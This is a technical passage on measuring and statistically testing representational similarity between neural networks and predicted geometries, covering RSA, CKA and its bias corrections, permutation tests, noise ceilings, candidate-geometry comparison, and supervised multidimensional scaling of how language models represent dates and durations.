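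In practice, RSA and CKA still give different numbers. RSA often uses unsquared distances or correlation distances, leaves out the diagonal, and subtracts a single overall mean or converts the distances to ranks. CKA subtracts the mean of every row and column. The results can differ greatly even for three conditions. If one system places them at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and another places them at 1, −2 and 1, the squared distances for pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are (1, 4, 1) and (9, 0, 9). Their Pearson correlation is −1, since the pair that is farthest apart in one system coincides in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.33, which Williams notes is the lowest possible value for three points in a plane. Linear CKA is 0 because the two sets of positions are uncorrelated.

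For a predicted matrix, the researcher also has to decide whether the entries are distances or squared distances. Squaring the step counts on the four-state ring gives the arch a score of 0.77, but the centred matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Treating the step counts as squared distances instead puts neighbouring states 1 apart and opposite states √2 apart, as in a square, and the arch scores 0.85. This treatment also works for trees, because points can always be placed so that their distances are the square roots of the tree's distances.

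CKA, like the whitened cosine, needs a baseline that predicts equal distances between all conditions. A network that keeps all twelve months equally far apart would have a linear CKA of 0.43 with the calendar circle, although it has no circular structure. Finite-sample bias raises scores further when there are few conditions.

### CKA as agreement between linear readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect these scores to what a later part of a network could compute. Suppose that a single downstream unit should output a target value zᵢ for each condition i, using a weighted sum w·xᵢ of the centred activations xᵢ. One choice of weights maximises

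(1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ (w·xᵢ) − (b/2)|w|²

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second, with b > 0, penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σᵢ zᵢxᵢ/(nb). The outputs for all conditions then form the vector Kz/(nb), where K is the centred Gram matrix. A second system with centred Gram matrix L produces a multiple of Lz for the same target, so the agreement between the two outputs is proportional to

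(Kz)·(Lz) = zᵀKLz

If the target values are uncorrelated random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this quantity is ⟨K,L⟩. Normalizing by the corresponding averages for each system with itself gives linear CKA, which therefore measures how well the two systems' readouts agree on average over random targets.

Penalising the size of the downstream unit's output instead of its weights leads to CCA. Under this penalty, a direction with little variance is as easy to read as any other. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends partly on whether a later layer can easily amplify a weak signal. Penalising both the output and the weights leads to measures between CKA and CCA.

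The average over targets can hide disagreement on a target that matters. The target (−1, 1, 1, −1), for example, separates the middle states from the end states. The arch supports an accurate readout of this target, while the line's output is zero for every state, yet their CKA is 0.91. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead choose fixed targets that suit the networks they are comparing. They also show that the best and worst agreement over all targets of a given length are easy to compute.

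Subtracting the two matrices instead of multiplying them gives the average squared difference between the readouts. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies this measure because its square has an unbiased estimator, while CKA has none. However, the measure depends on the scale of both matrices, so anyone testing a theory that predicts only ratios has to choose a scale for it.

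### Four alternatives

*Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one centred set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what mismatch remains. Its square is

tr K + tr L − 2 tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It therefore needs only the centred Gram matrices. *Mutual nearest neighbours* compares the k nearest neighbours of each condition in the two systems and averages the proportion that they share. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) also describes a hybrid, CKNNA, which computes a CKA-like score using only pairs that are neighbours in both systems.

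*Gromov-Wasserstein distance* doesn't assume that we know which condition in one system corresponds to which in the other. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which compares networks with human judgements of object images, defines it as the minimum over all assignments Γ of

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over i, j, k and l, and Γᵢₖ is the share of condition i that the assignment matches with condition k. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) notes that either table can contain shortest-path distances in a graph.

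| Index | What it ignores | What it detects | Can it use a predicted matrix without coordinates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Whether the two systems contain the same linear information, however weak | No, one has to construct points first |
| Procrustes distance | Shifts, rotations and reflections, and overall scale after normalisation | Mismatch between individual points | Yes, through a centred Gram matrix without negative eigenvalues |
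| Mutual nearest neighbours | Everything except which conditions are close neighbours | Agreement about local structure | Yes, but tied distances need a rule |
| Gromov-Wasserstein distance | The identity of the conditions, as well as shifts, rotations and reflections | Whether some assignment makes the distances agree | Yes, any table of distances |

The next table gives the arch's scores on the indices that keep the conditions matched. The Procrustes score is the largest cosine that any rotation gives between the two centred sets of coordinates, and mutual nearest neighbours uses k = 2.

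| Index | Line | Square | All equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.75 | undefined |

CCA gives the best score to the wrong theory that all states are equally far apart, because four equidistant points span three dimensions, and an invertible linear map can turn them into any other four points that span three dimensions. CKA gives the best score to the line, and Procrustes to the square. CKA weights components by their variances and Procrustes by their standard deviations, so the arch's height, which the line lacks, affects the Procrustes score more. When the best-scoring theory depends on the index, the researcher needs to choose the index before seeing the scores.

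Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, but that a small average difference does not guarantee a small Procrustes distance if the two Gram matrices differ along many directions. For example, if half of a network's variance lies along one predicted direction and the rest is spread evenly over 100 others, its linear CKA with the prediction is 0.995, but its Procrustes similarity is only 0.71.

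Local and global indices can also disagree in large networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested the claim that image and language models become more alike as they get larger. After a correction for chance, the trend largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but items still had significantly similar neighbours across the models.

Gromov-Wasserstein distance is useful when the correspondence between conditions is unknown, but a theory about months or game states usually specifies it. Suppose a network places the four states at the corners of a square, but in the order 1–3–2–4. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance to the predicted square is zero, because some reassignment of the states fits perfectly. The RSA correlation is −0.5, which correctly shows the states are in the wrong places.

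Symmetry causes a related difficulty. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that data determine a unique match between two models only if the distribution of the data breaks every symmetry of the underlying shape. Twelve months evenly spaced on a circle can be mapped onto themselves by 12 rotations, each with or without a reflection, so even a perfect match leaves 24 possible assignments, and the distances alone don't determine which point is January.

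## Chance levels and statistical tests

A raw CKA score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated activations would score. The 0.43 that a network with twelve equidistant months scores against the calendar circle follows from the eigenvalues of the two matrices. The network's centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the centring matrix J, which has eleven eigenvalues of 1, and the circle's has two eigenvalues of 6. Their inner product is 12, and their norms are √11 and √72, so

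CKA = 12 / √(11 × 72) = √(2/11) = 0.43

The months in this network are all equally far apart, so shuffling their names changes neither the distances nor the score. For this network, 0.43 is therefore exactly the chance level.

### What sets the chance level

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average linear CKA over all ways of shuffling n conditions:

chance CKA = √(P₁ × P₂) / (n − 1)

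Here P₁ and P₂ are the *effective dimensions* of the two systems. If the principal components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

P = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and it is lower if a few of them dominate.

| Comparison | Conditions | Effective dimensions | Chance CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle and equidistant months | 12 | 2 and 11 | 0.43 |
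| Circle and another circle | 12 | 2 and 2 | 0.18 |
| Two isotropic networks with 4,096 units | 1,000 | 803 and 803 | 0.80 |
| Two networks dominated by a few components | 1,000 | 20 and 20 | 0.02 |

"Isotropic" means that the activations vary equally in every direction. For two independent isotropic networks with d units each, chance CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which gives 4,096/5,096 = 0.80 in the third row. In a space with many more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. Both networks therefore place all the inputs almost equally far apart, and CKA is high because the two arrangements do match.

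Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so their effective dimension and chance level are lower. The chance level also depends on the predicted geometry. If the activations for the twelve months have an effective dimension of 9, the chance level is 0.39 for a circle and 0.27 for a line. A score of 0.35 would be above chance for the line and below chance for the circle.

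### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Diagonal entries are squared lengths, which are never negative, so multiplying the two diagonals together adds to the score even if the networks have nothing in common. *Debiased CKA* replaces HSIC, the numerator of CKA, with an estimator that sets both diagonals to zero and corrects for the row and column means:

HSICᵤ = [sum(K∘L) + sum(K) sum(L) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2 r(K)·r(L) / (n−2)] / (n(n−3))

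K and L are the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, K∘L is their entrywise product, and r(K) is the vector of row sums of K. The score is HSICᵤ(K,L) / √(HSICᵤ(K,K) × HSICᵤ(L,L)).

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares a random matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 features. An approximation quoted in the paper gives an ordinary CKA of 0.07 at 10 features and 0.71 at 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

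They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, even when they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. For magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was the same for the correct and shuffled pairings. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the correctly paired MRI data and zero for all the other data. Without the shuffled control, the ordinary scores would have looked like evidence that the classifiers resemble the brain.

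Debiasing corrects the average chance score but does not remove the variation around it. Shi and colleagues show that debiased scores from shuffled data have a variance of 2/(n(n − 3)) for n conditions. The standard deviation is 0.001 for 1,000 conditions but 0.14 for twelve, such as the months, so a debiased score of 0.2 for the months could easily be luck. If the months are exactly equidistant, HSICᵤ(K,K) is zero and the score is undefined, as is the Pearson correlation with a prediction of equal distances.

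In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 captions and compared its activations with an image model's embeddings of the matching pictures. Debiased CKA was 0.41 for activations averaged over the generated text and 0.18 for activations averaged over the prompt. With 1,024 items, shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only 0.0014, so both results are far above chance.

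### Searching many layers

Choosing the best-matching pair of layers also raises the chance level. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the chance scores for these pairs were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above their average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real increase is smaller, but deeper models still have more pairs that could match by chance.

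Gröger and colleagues studied this problem together with the effect of width. In simulations with unrelated random activations, the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. They also proved that width inflates CKA even when two networks share some signal. If a common isotropic signal accounts for half of the variance in each network, the true CKA is 0.25, but the measured score approaches 1 as the networks get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed. The average chance score of RSA correlations stayed near zero at all widths. For mutual nearest neighbours, with k neighbours and n inputs, it is k/(n − 1) at any width.

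Their remedy works for any score with a known maximum. They shuffle the inputs of one model at least 200 times, recompute the score each time, and find the threshold τ that at most 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score and 1 is the maximum. With a threshold of 0.40, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.17, while 1 remains 1. If s is the best score over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must apply the same new order to every layer, and the researcher must again keep only the best score. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best still inflates the result.

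### Do larger models converge?

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to test the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the claim that image and language models become more alike as they grow more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned pictures. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its best score with the vision models.

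| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the weaker trend for the global measures does not mean that the models are unrelated. But most pairs showed no significant match under Gaussian CKA with a very narrow bandwidth, which depends on the exact distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are.

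Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about global measures. They found that the threshold for a best-of-all-layers score depends on the layers with the highest effective dimension, even if the best match is in other layers. If the effective dimension of those layers grows quickly with model size, calibration can hide or reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared only the middle layer or only the last layer, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested.

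However, these trends are fragile. LLaMA-1 provided only three model sizes, and in another family, leaving out one preprocessing step reversed the trends at the middle layer for both CKA and shared neighbours. It is therefore still unclear whether the global geometry converges.

The overlap between two models' nearest neighbours also depends on the number of items. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. With few items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other vehicle, while with millions it may be the same car from the same angle. The two models' neighbours match in broad category but not in these finer distinctions.

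*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shared structure isn't only local. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the smallest total length of links, and finds that the overlap between trees still grows with capability after calibration. But these trees always include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88% of the links two models share, so much of this evidence repeats the result for neighbours.

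### A permutation test for a predicted matrix

The same shuffling gives a significance test for a theory's predicted matrix:

1. Compute the score between the predicted and measured matrices.
2. Put the conditions of the predicted matrix in a random order, moving each row and its matching column together. Leave the measured matrix alone.
3. Compute the score again. If the reported score is the best over several layers, use the same order for every layer and keep the best score.
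4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The two added ones count the original order as one of the possible orders. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Step 2 must shuffle conditions, not individual cells, to preserve the dependence between distances that share a condition.

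The distances in the four-state arch have a correlation of 0.95 with the distances along a line. Four states have 24 possible orders, but reversing a line doesn't change its distances, so shuffling the states gives 12 different predicted matrices. The true order scores highest, so p = 1/12 = 0.083, which is the lowest p-value that four states on a line can give. Shuffling the six cells instead would give 60 different matrices. The original would again score highest, so p would be 1/60 = 0.017, and the result would wrongly appear significant.

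A theory's symmetries limit how low the p-value can go when an experiment has few states. Four states on a ring have only three distinct arrangements, so p cannot fall below 1/3. Eight states have 2,520, so Jerpelea could compare the true order with 2,519 others. Twelve months on a circle have almost 20 million.

The test also assumes that all orders are equally likely if the theory is unrelated to the activations. Gröger and colleagues point out that grouped data violate this assumption. For example, the conditions might be the months in English and in French, and the network might separate the two languages. The test should then shuffle the months only within each language, so that the shuffled data keep the difference between languages.

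### What a significant result leaves open

A low p-value is evidence that the predicted and measured distances are related, but not that the predicted shape is right. If a theory predicted that a network places the months on a circle, but the network placed them on a straight line from January to December, the network's distances would still correlate at 0.55 with the circle's chord lengths. Hardly any shuffled order of the months would score as high, so p would be below 0.001 even though the theory is wrong about the shape.

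Schütt and colleagues, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, call it a fallacy to treat a significant score as support for one particular model. They expect most models to reach significance, because physically very similar conditions tend to be close together in any representation. Choosing between a line and a circle as the predicted geometry therefore requires comparing their scores directly.

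### New conditions, prompts and networks

A permutation test applies only to the conditions in the experiment. Whether the result would hold for other conditions depends on how the researcher chose the ones tested. An experiment that includes all twelve months leaves no others to generalise to, but fifty cities are a sample, and another fifty might give a different score.

The *bootstrap* estimates this variation from a single experiment. We draw 50 cities at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. We then build both matrices for the new list and compute the score. The standard deviation of the score over many draws estimates its uncertainty. When a city appears twice, the distance between its two copies is zero in both matrices. Those cells must be left out because any theory would predict them correctly.

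In simulations, Schütt and colleagues found that the bootstrap was accurate with 40 or more conditions and overestimated the uncertainty with fewer. They also tested for a difference between two equally good models using only the variation between subjects, which ignores the uncertainty from the choice of conditions. With 40 subjects, this test wrongly found a difference in up to 60% of cases. Adding subjects made this worse, because it made the scores more precise for those particular conditions without making the conditions more representative.

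Researchers can treat each training run of a neural network from a different random seed as a subject. Testing a claim about networks trained on a certain task requires several such runs, but a claim about Llama-3.1-8B requires only that model. Wang and colleagues repeated their text generation with five random seeds and found an average standard deviation of 0.005, so the score for Qwen3-14B is stable across the generated texts, though a retrained model might give a different result.

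Prompt templates can be a random factor too. With only a few seeds or templates, the bootstrap underestimates the variance by a factor of (m − 1)/m, where m is their number, so with four templates the estimate is a quarter too low. Schütt and colleagues recommend a t-test on the separate scores when there are fewer than about 20 subjects and the conditions are fixed.

To generalise to new conditions and new networks at once, one can resample both, but the simplest version counts the noise three times. Let C and S be the variances due to the choice of conditions and seeds, and let N be the variance from noise and from interactions between the two. For large samples:

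- resampling conditions alone gives V₁ = C + N
- resampling seeds alone gives V₂ = S + N
- resampling both gives V₃ = C + S + 3N

The correct variance is C + S + N, which equals 2(V₁ + V₂) − V₃.

### Theories with adjustable parameters

Some theories have parameters that the researcher fits to the activations, such as the rate σ at which the co-occurrence of months falls with the time between them. Fitting raises the score even if the theory is wrong, so the test needs *cross-validation*. The researcher fits σ using some of the months and scores the prediction on the others. If the claim extends to new networks, the test should also use different training runs.

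This leaves much of the data unused. Schütt and colleagues suggest three groups for 12 to 23 conditions. With twelve months, each group has four months and six distances, so the three tests together use only 18 of the 66 distances. The other 48 are between months in different groups. The result therefore depends heavily on which months happen to be grouped together.

Schütt and colleagues remove this extra variation by making the division twice for every bootstrap sample. If B is the bootstrap variance and G is the variance due to the division, the result from a single division has variance B + G, and the average of two has variance B + G/2. Doubling the second variance and subtracting the first leaves B.

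Cross-validation cannot correct for choices made after looking at all the data, such as Modell and colleagues' logarithmic scale for years.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect theory may not reach a score of 1, because the measured matrix contains noise. The *noise ceiling* is the highest score one could expect from the true geometry, given the variation in the data. In brain studies, researchers usually estimate it from the agreement between subjects. Correlating each subject's matrix with the average of the other subjects' matrices gives a lower bound on the ceiling, and including the subject in the average gives an upper bound. A theory that scores 0.40 explains the data almost as well as possible if the ceiling is 0.42, but leaves much unexplained if the ceiling is 0.90.

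For a theory about a fixed set of prompts, a language model's activations contain practically no noise, so the ceiling is 1. For a theory about months in general, the variation between prompts can play the part of noise. One divides the prompts into two random halves, computes a measured matrix from each, and correlates the two. If the correlation is r and the errors in the two halves are independent and equally large, the true matrix should have a correlation of about

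√(2r / (1 + r))

with the matrix from all the prompts. For r = 0.6, the ceiling is 0.87.

For a theory about every network trained on a task, the agreement between training runs is a better reference than the agreement between prompts. It can be much lower, since two runs may solve the task with different geometries. Koepke and colleagues test their claim about images and text against a similar reference, the agreement between models trained on the same kind of data. The agreement between image and language models came close to this level for broad categories but was well below it for the overall arrangement of the items.

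## Comparing several candidate geometries with the same activations

A wrong prediction can beat chance if it resembles the true geometry, so researchers compare several *candidate geometries* with the same activations. Two candidates can predict similar distances. If distance is the number of steps between months, January and December are eleven apart on a line and one apart on a ring. But the line and the ring give the same distance for 51 of the 66 pairs of months, those at most six steps apart on the line. Over all 66 pairs, the two sets of distances correlate at 0.53, so a network whose activations matched the line exactly would still score 0.53 against the ring.

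### Choosing conditions that separate the candidates

The choice of months determines how easily an experiment can tell the line from the ring:

| Months tested | Pairs | Pairs on which line and ring differ | Correlation between line and ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| All twelve | 66 | 15 | 0.53 |
| January, February, June, July, November, December | 15 | 4 | 0.03 |
| January, June, July, December | 6 | 1 | −0.05 |

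The last set is too small for a permutation test because its ring distances have only six distinct arrangements, compared with 360 for the set of six months.

One can estimate how often each set would identify the right candidate. Suppose the ring is correct and each measured distance equals b times the ring distance plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The ring then gets a higher Pearson correlation than the line with probability

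Φ( (b/σ) × √(Q(1 − r)/2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the correlation between the two candidates, and Q is the sum of squared deviations of the ring distances from their mean. With b = 1 and σ = 4 steps, the ring wins 94% of the time with all twelve months and 89% with the set of six. But six months need only half as many prompts. If the experimenter uses the savings to double the prompts for each month, the noise shrinks by a factor of √2 and the ring wins 96% of the time. The formula ignores the dependence between distances that share a month, so these figures are only approximate.

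For candidates without a simple formula, one can simulate the comparison. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), the candidates are neural networks. Each in turn supplies the "true" distances for a set of stimuli, with or without added noise, and the set's score is the proportion of simulations in which the network that supplied the distances also predicts them best. The comparison uses each network's best-matching layer. The true distances come from separate instances of the networks, so a candidate cannot predict them best merely because it is being compared with itself.

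### Comparing the scores directly

The simplest way to compare candidates is to compute the same score for each and subtract. To estimate the uncertainty of the difference, one recomputes both scores on each bootstrap sample and takes the standard deviation of their difference across the samples. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends estimating this variance for every pair of candidates. Two similar candidates tend to score high or low on the same samples, so their difference can be clear even when their separate error bars overlap.

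A significant difference shows that one candidate is closer to the measured geometry than the other, but the closer one may still be wrong. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of the scores is a poor guide to how well an experiment separates the candidates. Two candidates with correlations of 0.10 and 0.05 can be easy to tell apart if there are enough conditions, while two with correlations of 0.90 and 0.89 may not be.

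Gao and colleagues also compared how well two sets of word features, frequency and emotional content, explain people's responses when deciding whether a string of letters is a word. With all 4,026 words, frequency did better under every method they tried. With small samples, the stability of this result depended on the distance measure and on how they had preprocessed the features.

### Partial correlation and regression

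A *partial correlation* measures whether one candidate accounts for anything that another misses. If m is the measured matrix and A and B are the candidates, the partial correlation of m with A, controlling for B, is

r(m,A | B) = [r(m,A) − r(m,B) r(A,B)] / √[(1 − r(m,B)²)(1 − r(A,B)²)]

In the four-state arch, the measured distances correlate at 0.95 with the line and 0.58 with the ring, and the two candidates correlate at 0.32 with each other. The partial correlation is 0.99 for the line, controlling for the ring, and 0.95 for the ring, controlling for the line, although the four states do not form a ring.

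A partial correlation concerns only the variance that the other candidate leaves unexplained, however little that is. The line explains 90% of the variance in the measured distances. Most of the rest arises because the ends of the arch are closer together than the line predicts. The ring predicts that they are closer than they are, because it puts them right next to each other.

*Regression on several predicted matrices* shows how much is at stake. It fits the measured distances as a weighted sum of the candidates' distances plus a constant:

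measured ≈ 2.1 + 2.8 × line + 1.6 × ring

The line alone explains 90% of the variance, the ring alone explains 33%, and the two together explain 99%. About a quarter of the variance is common to both candidates, and the regression cannot attribute it to either one.

The ring's positive weight could come from a candidate missing from the regression rather than from a network that combines a line with a ring. For example, if the states are evenly spaced along a semicircle, states one, two and three steps apart have distances of 1, 1.73 and 2, which correlate at 0.994 with the measured distances. Controlling for the semicircle instead of the line reduces the ring's partial correlation from 0.95 to 0.45, and this correlation applies only to the roughly 1% of the variance that the semicircle leaves unexplained.

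Regression becomes unreliable when candidates are nearly the same. For the twelve months, step counts around the ring correlate with chord lengths at 0.97, so only 5% of the variation in one is independent of the other. The variance of their estimated weights is about 19 times what it would be without the correlation, so a little noise can shift weight from one to the other. Standard regression software also treats the 66 distances as independent, which makes its p-values too small, so resampling or shuffling whole conditions is safer.

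### Weighted combinations

Sometimes the theory itself says that several structures are present but not how strong each one is. If they occupy perpendicular directions in activation space, their squared distances add up:

d² = w₁d₁² + w₂d₂², with w₁ and w₂ at least 0

For example, if d₁ is the distance between two months along a line and d₂ is the chord between them on a circle, the formula describes one turn of a helix, with December above January. A negative weight would require a direction with negative squared length, so fits should allow only nonnegative weights.

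The weights, like other fitted parameters, need cross-validation. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, this takes at least six conditions, because each half needs three to give several distances to compare. If the combination predicts new conditions better than either part alone, both parts help describe the geometry. But as with the arch, they may together be approximating a third shape.

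Fixing the weights in advance can lead to the wrong candidate. In one simulation, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats the layers of a neural network as candidates and generates artificial brain scans from one of them. Each voxel in a scan averages the activity of nearby units, and the analysis treats the size of the averaging region as unknown. Candidates with a fixed region size systematically led to the wrong layer. Recovering the right layer required flexible candidates, which could select a region size or combine several.

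### How flexible fitting can pick the wrong model

Too much flexibility in fitting the candidates to the data can make them indistinguishable. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and the choices of people who picked the odd one out of three pictures. For each model, they fitted a matrix W that could stretch and mix the units of its final layer in any linear way, to bring pictures people considered similar closer together. For a layer with 1,000 units, W has a million adjustable numbers.

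One fitted model at a time then generated artificial choices, with about as much randomness as human choices. All 20 models, including the one that had generated the data, were fitted to these choices from scratch and compared on how well they predicted choices about new pictures. If the method worked, the model that had generated the data would predict best.

With a few thousand choices, the model that generated the data won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. With 4.2 million choices, it still won less than 80% of the time. The errors were systematic. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often won on data that other models had generated, and four of the 20 models ranked worse than second on average on their own data.

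Testing on new pictures guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't solve this problem. If a linear map can give model A nearly the same geometry as model B, A will also predict B's choices about new pictures. The number of adjustable parameters was not the main cause, since reducing every model to 500 principal components did not help. Misidentification was more common when fitting W greatly changed the generating model's geometry, or when that model's fitted geometry had a high effective dimension.

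Restricting W made the right model easier to identify but made predictions less accurate. On the human data, the most flexible fits were the most accurate, yet no single model was significantly better than all the others. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing stimuli on which the models disagree, constraining the fit, and running this kind of simulation before interpreting which model fits best. Their results concern choices rather than activations, so the exact percentages don't apply to RSA. A combination of two or three predicted matrices is also far less flexible than W.

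Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated brain scans. The true model and its rival had the same number of features and shared many of them. Learning weights for the features improved both models' match to new data but did not consistently make the true model easier to identify.

### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Tiblias and colleagues developed a method for comparing shapes that also fits a linear map, but a much smaller one. *Supervised multidimensional scaling* starts with a numerical label y for each input, such as the position of a date in the year, and a distance function d that defines a candidate shape. It then looks for a projection W from the activations x to three dimensions that makes the following loss small:

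loss = Σ ( |W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ,yⱼ)² )²

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. Minimising this directly is expensive. The method instead uses classical multidimensional scaling to turn the predicted distances into target coordinates, and then fits W by linear regression with a small penalty on large weights. The score is the *stress* on inputs that were not used for fitting:

S = Σ ( |W(xᵢ − xⱼ)| − d(yᵢ,yⱼ) )² / Σ d(yᵢ,yⱼ)²

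A perfect match has a stress of 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so a higher score means a better match. The table lists their seven distance functions and the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on four tasks. In the functions, δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ| and M is the largest label.

| Shape | Distance | Dates | Seasons | Durations | Historical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1.85 | 6.31 | 1.87 | 1.81 |
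| Logarithmic line | \|log yᵢ − log yⱼ\| | 1.23 | 6.23 | **2.94** | 1.74 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2.15 | 6.55 | 2.10 | **1.99** |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(π\|log yᵢ − log yⱼ\|/2) | 1.96 | 6.43 | 2.35 | 1.92 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | **2.27** | 6.52 | 1.87 | 1.71 |
| Discrete circle | min(δ, M + 1 − δ) | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 | 0.46 | **6.85** | 1.16 | 0.58 |

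Dates fitted a circle best, seasons fitted clusters, and durations fitted a logarithmic line in all seven models that Tiblias and colleagues analysed this way. They caution that their durations, which ranged from one day to four years, were spaced roughly logarithmically, so the logarithmic shape might come from the dataset. Twentieth-century historical events fitted a semicircle in all four instruction-tuned models.

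For a task about which people live closest to each other, one study compared four arrangements of cities: a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere with straight-line distances through its interior, and distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere with straight-line distances scored highest in all three models tested. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored 2.29, compared with 2.12 for surface distances. Surface distances, like step counts around a ring, cannot be reproduced exactly by points in Euclidean space, which may account for some of the gap.

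#### Near-ties between shapes

Many of the scores are close. For dates, the circle has a stress of 0.104, the discrete circle 0.110 and the semicircle 0.117. When Tiblias and colleagues repeated a tenfold cross-validation five times, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the next one to three shapes. They then tested for differences across 500 bootstrap samples and found a clear best shape for every task but one.

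That test overstates the evidence because bootstrap samples all come from the same data. Drawing more of them makes the average score more precise but adds no information about the network. The relevant uncertainty is the standard deviation across samples, not the standard error of their mean. For dates, the reported standard errors of 0.004 and 0.005 imply standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.11, while the circle's score is only 0.06 higher than the discrete circle's. The difference may still be reliable if the two scores rise and fall together across samples, but checking this requires the standard deviation of the difference.

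The exception was a task that sorted dates into warm and cold months. With two groups there is only one distance to fit, so six of the seven shapes scored exactly the same. The circle failed because the labels 0 and 1 fall on the same point of a circle of length 1. The cluster shape is at a disadvantage when there are many labels, because three dimensions have room for only four equidistant points. Its low score for dates therefore doesn't rule out that all 365 days are about equally far apart in the network's activations.

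#### Shuffled labels and noise

As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and fitted the best shape for each task again. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score fell by 0.93 to about 1.0, so the method does not find a good circle in just any activations. But for times of day in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, shuffling lowered the score by only 0.07, so the circle was barely better than chance.

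The shuffled-label control also matters for comparing shapes, because their chance scores differ. If the labels are evenly spread and the projected points are random, the best possible scaling gives an expected −log S of about 1.01 for points in a plane scored against a circle, but only 0.55 for points on a line scored against a line. The control results are consistent with this. Shuffled dates scored 0.81 to 1.00 against the circle, and shuffled durations scored 0.45 to 0.52 against the logarithmic line. For dates, the circle scored 0.41 higher than the line, which is no more than the gap of about 0.46 expected by chance. A fairer comparison would shuffle the labels for every candidate, not only the winner.

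The researchers also added random noise to the activations at the date's final token in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise within the fitted subspace steadily lowered the accuracy of the answers, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore relies on information in the fitted subspace. But the noise would also lower accuracy if the dates lay along a line in that subspace, so the experiment does not favour the circle over the other candidate geometries.

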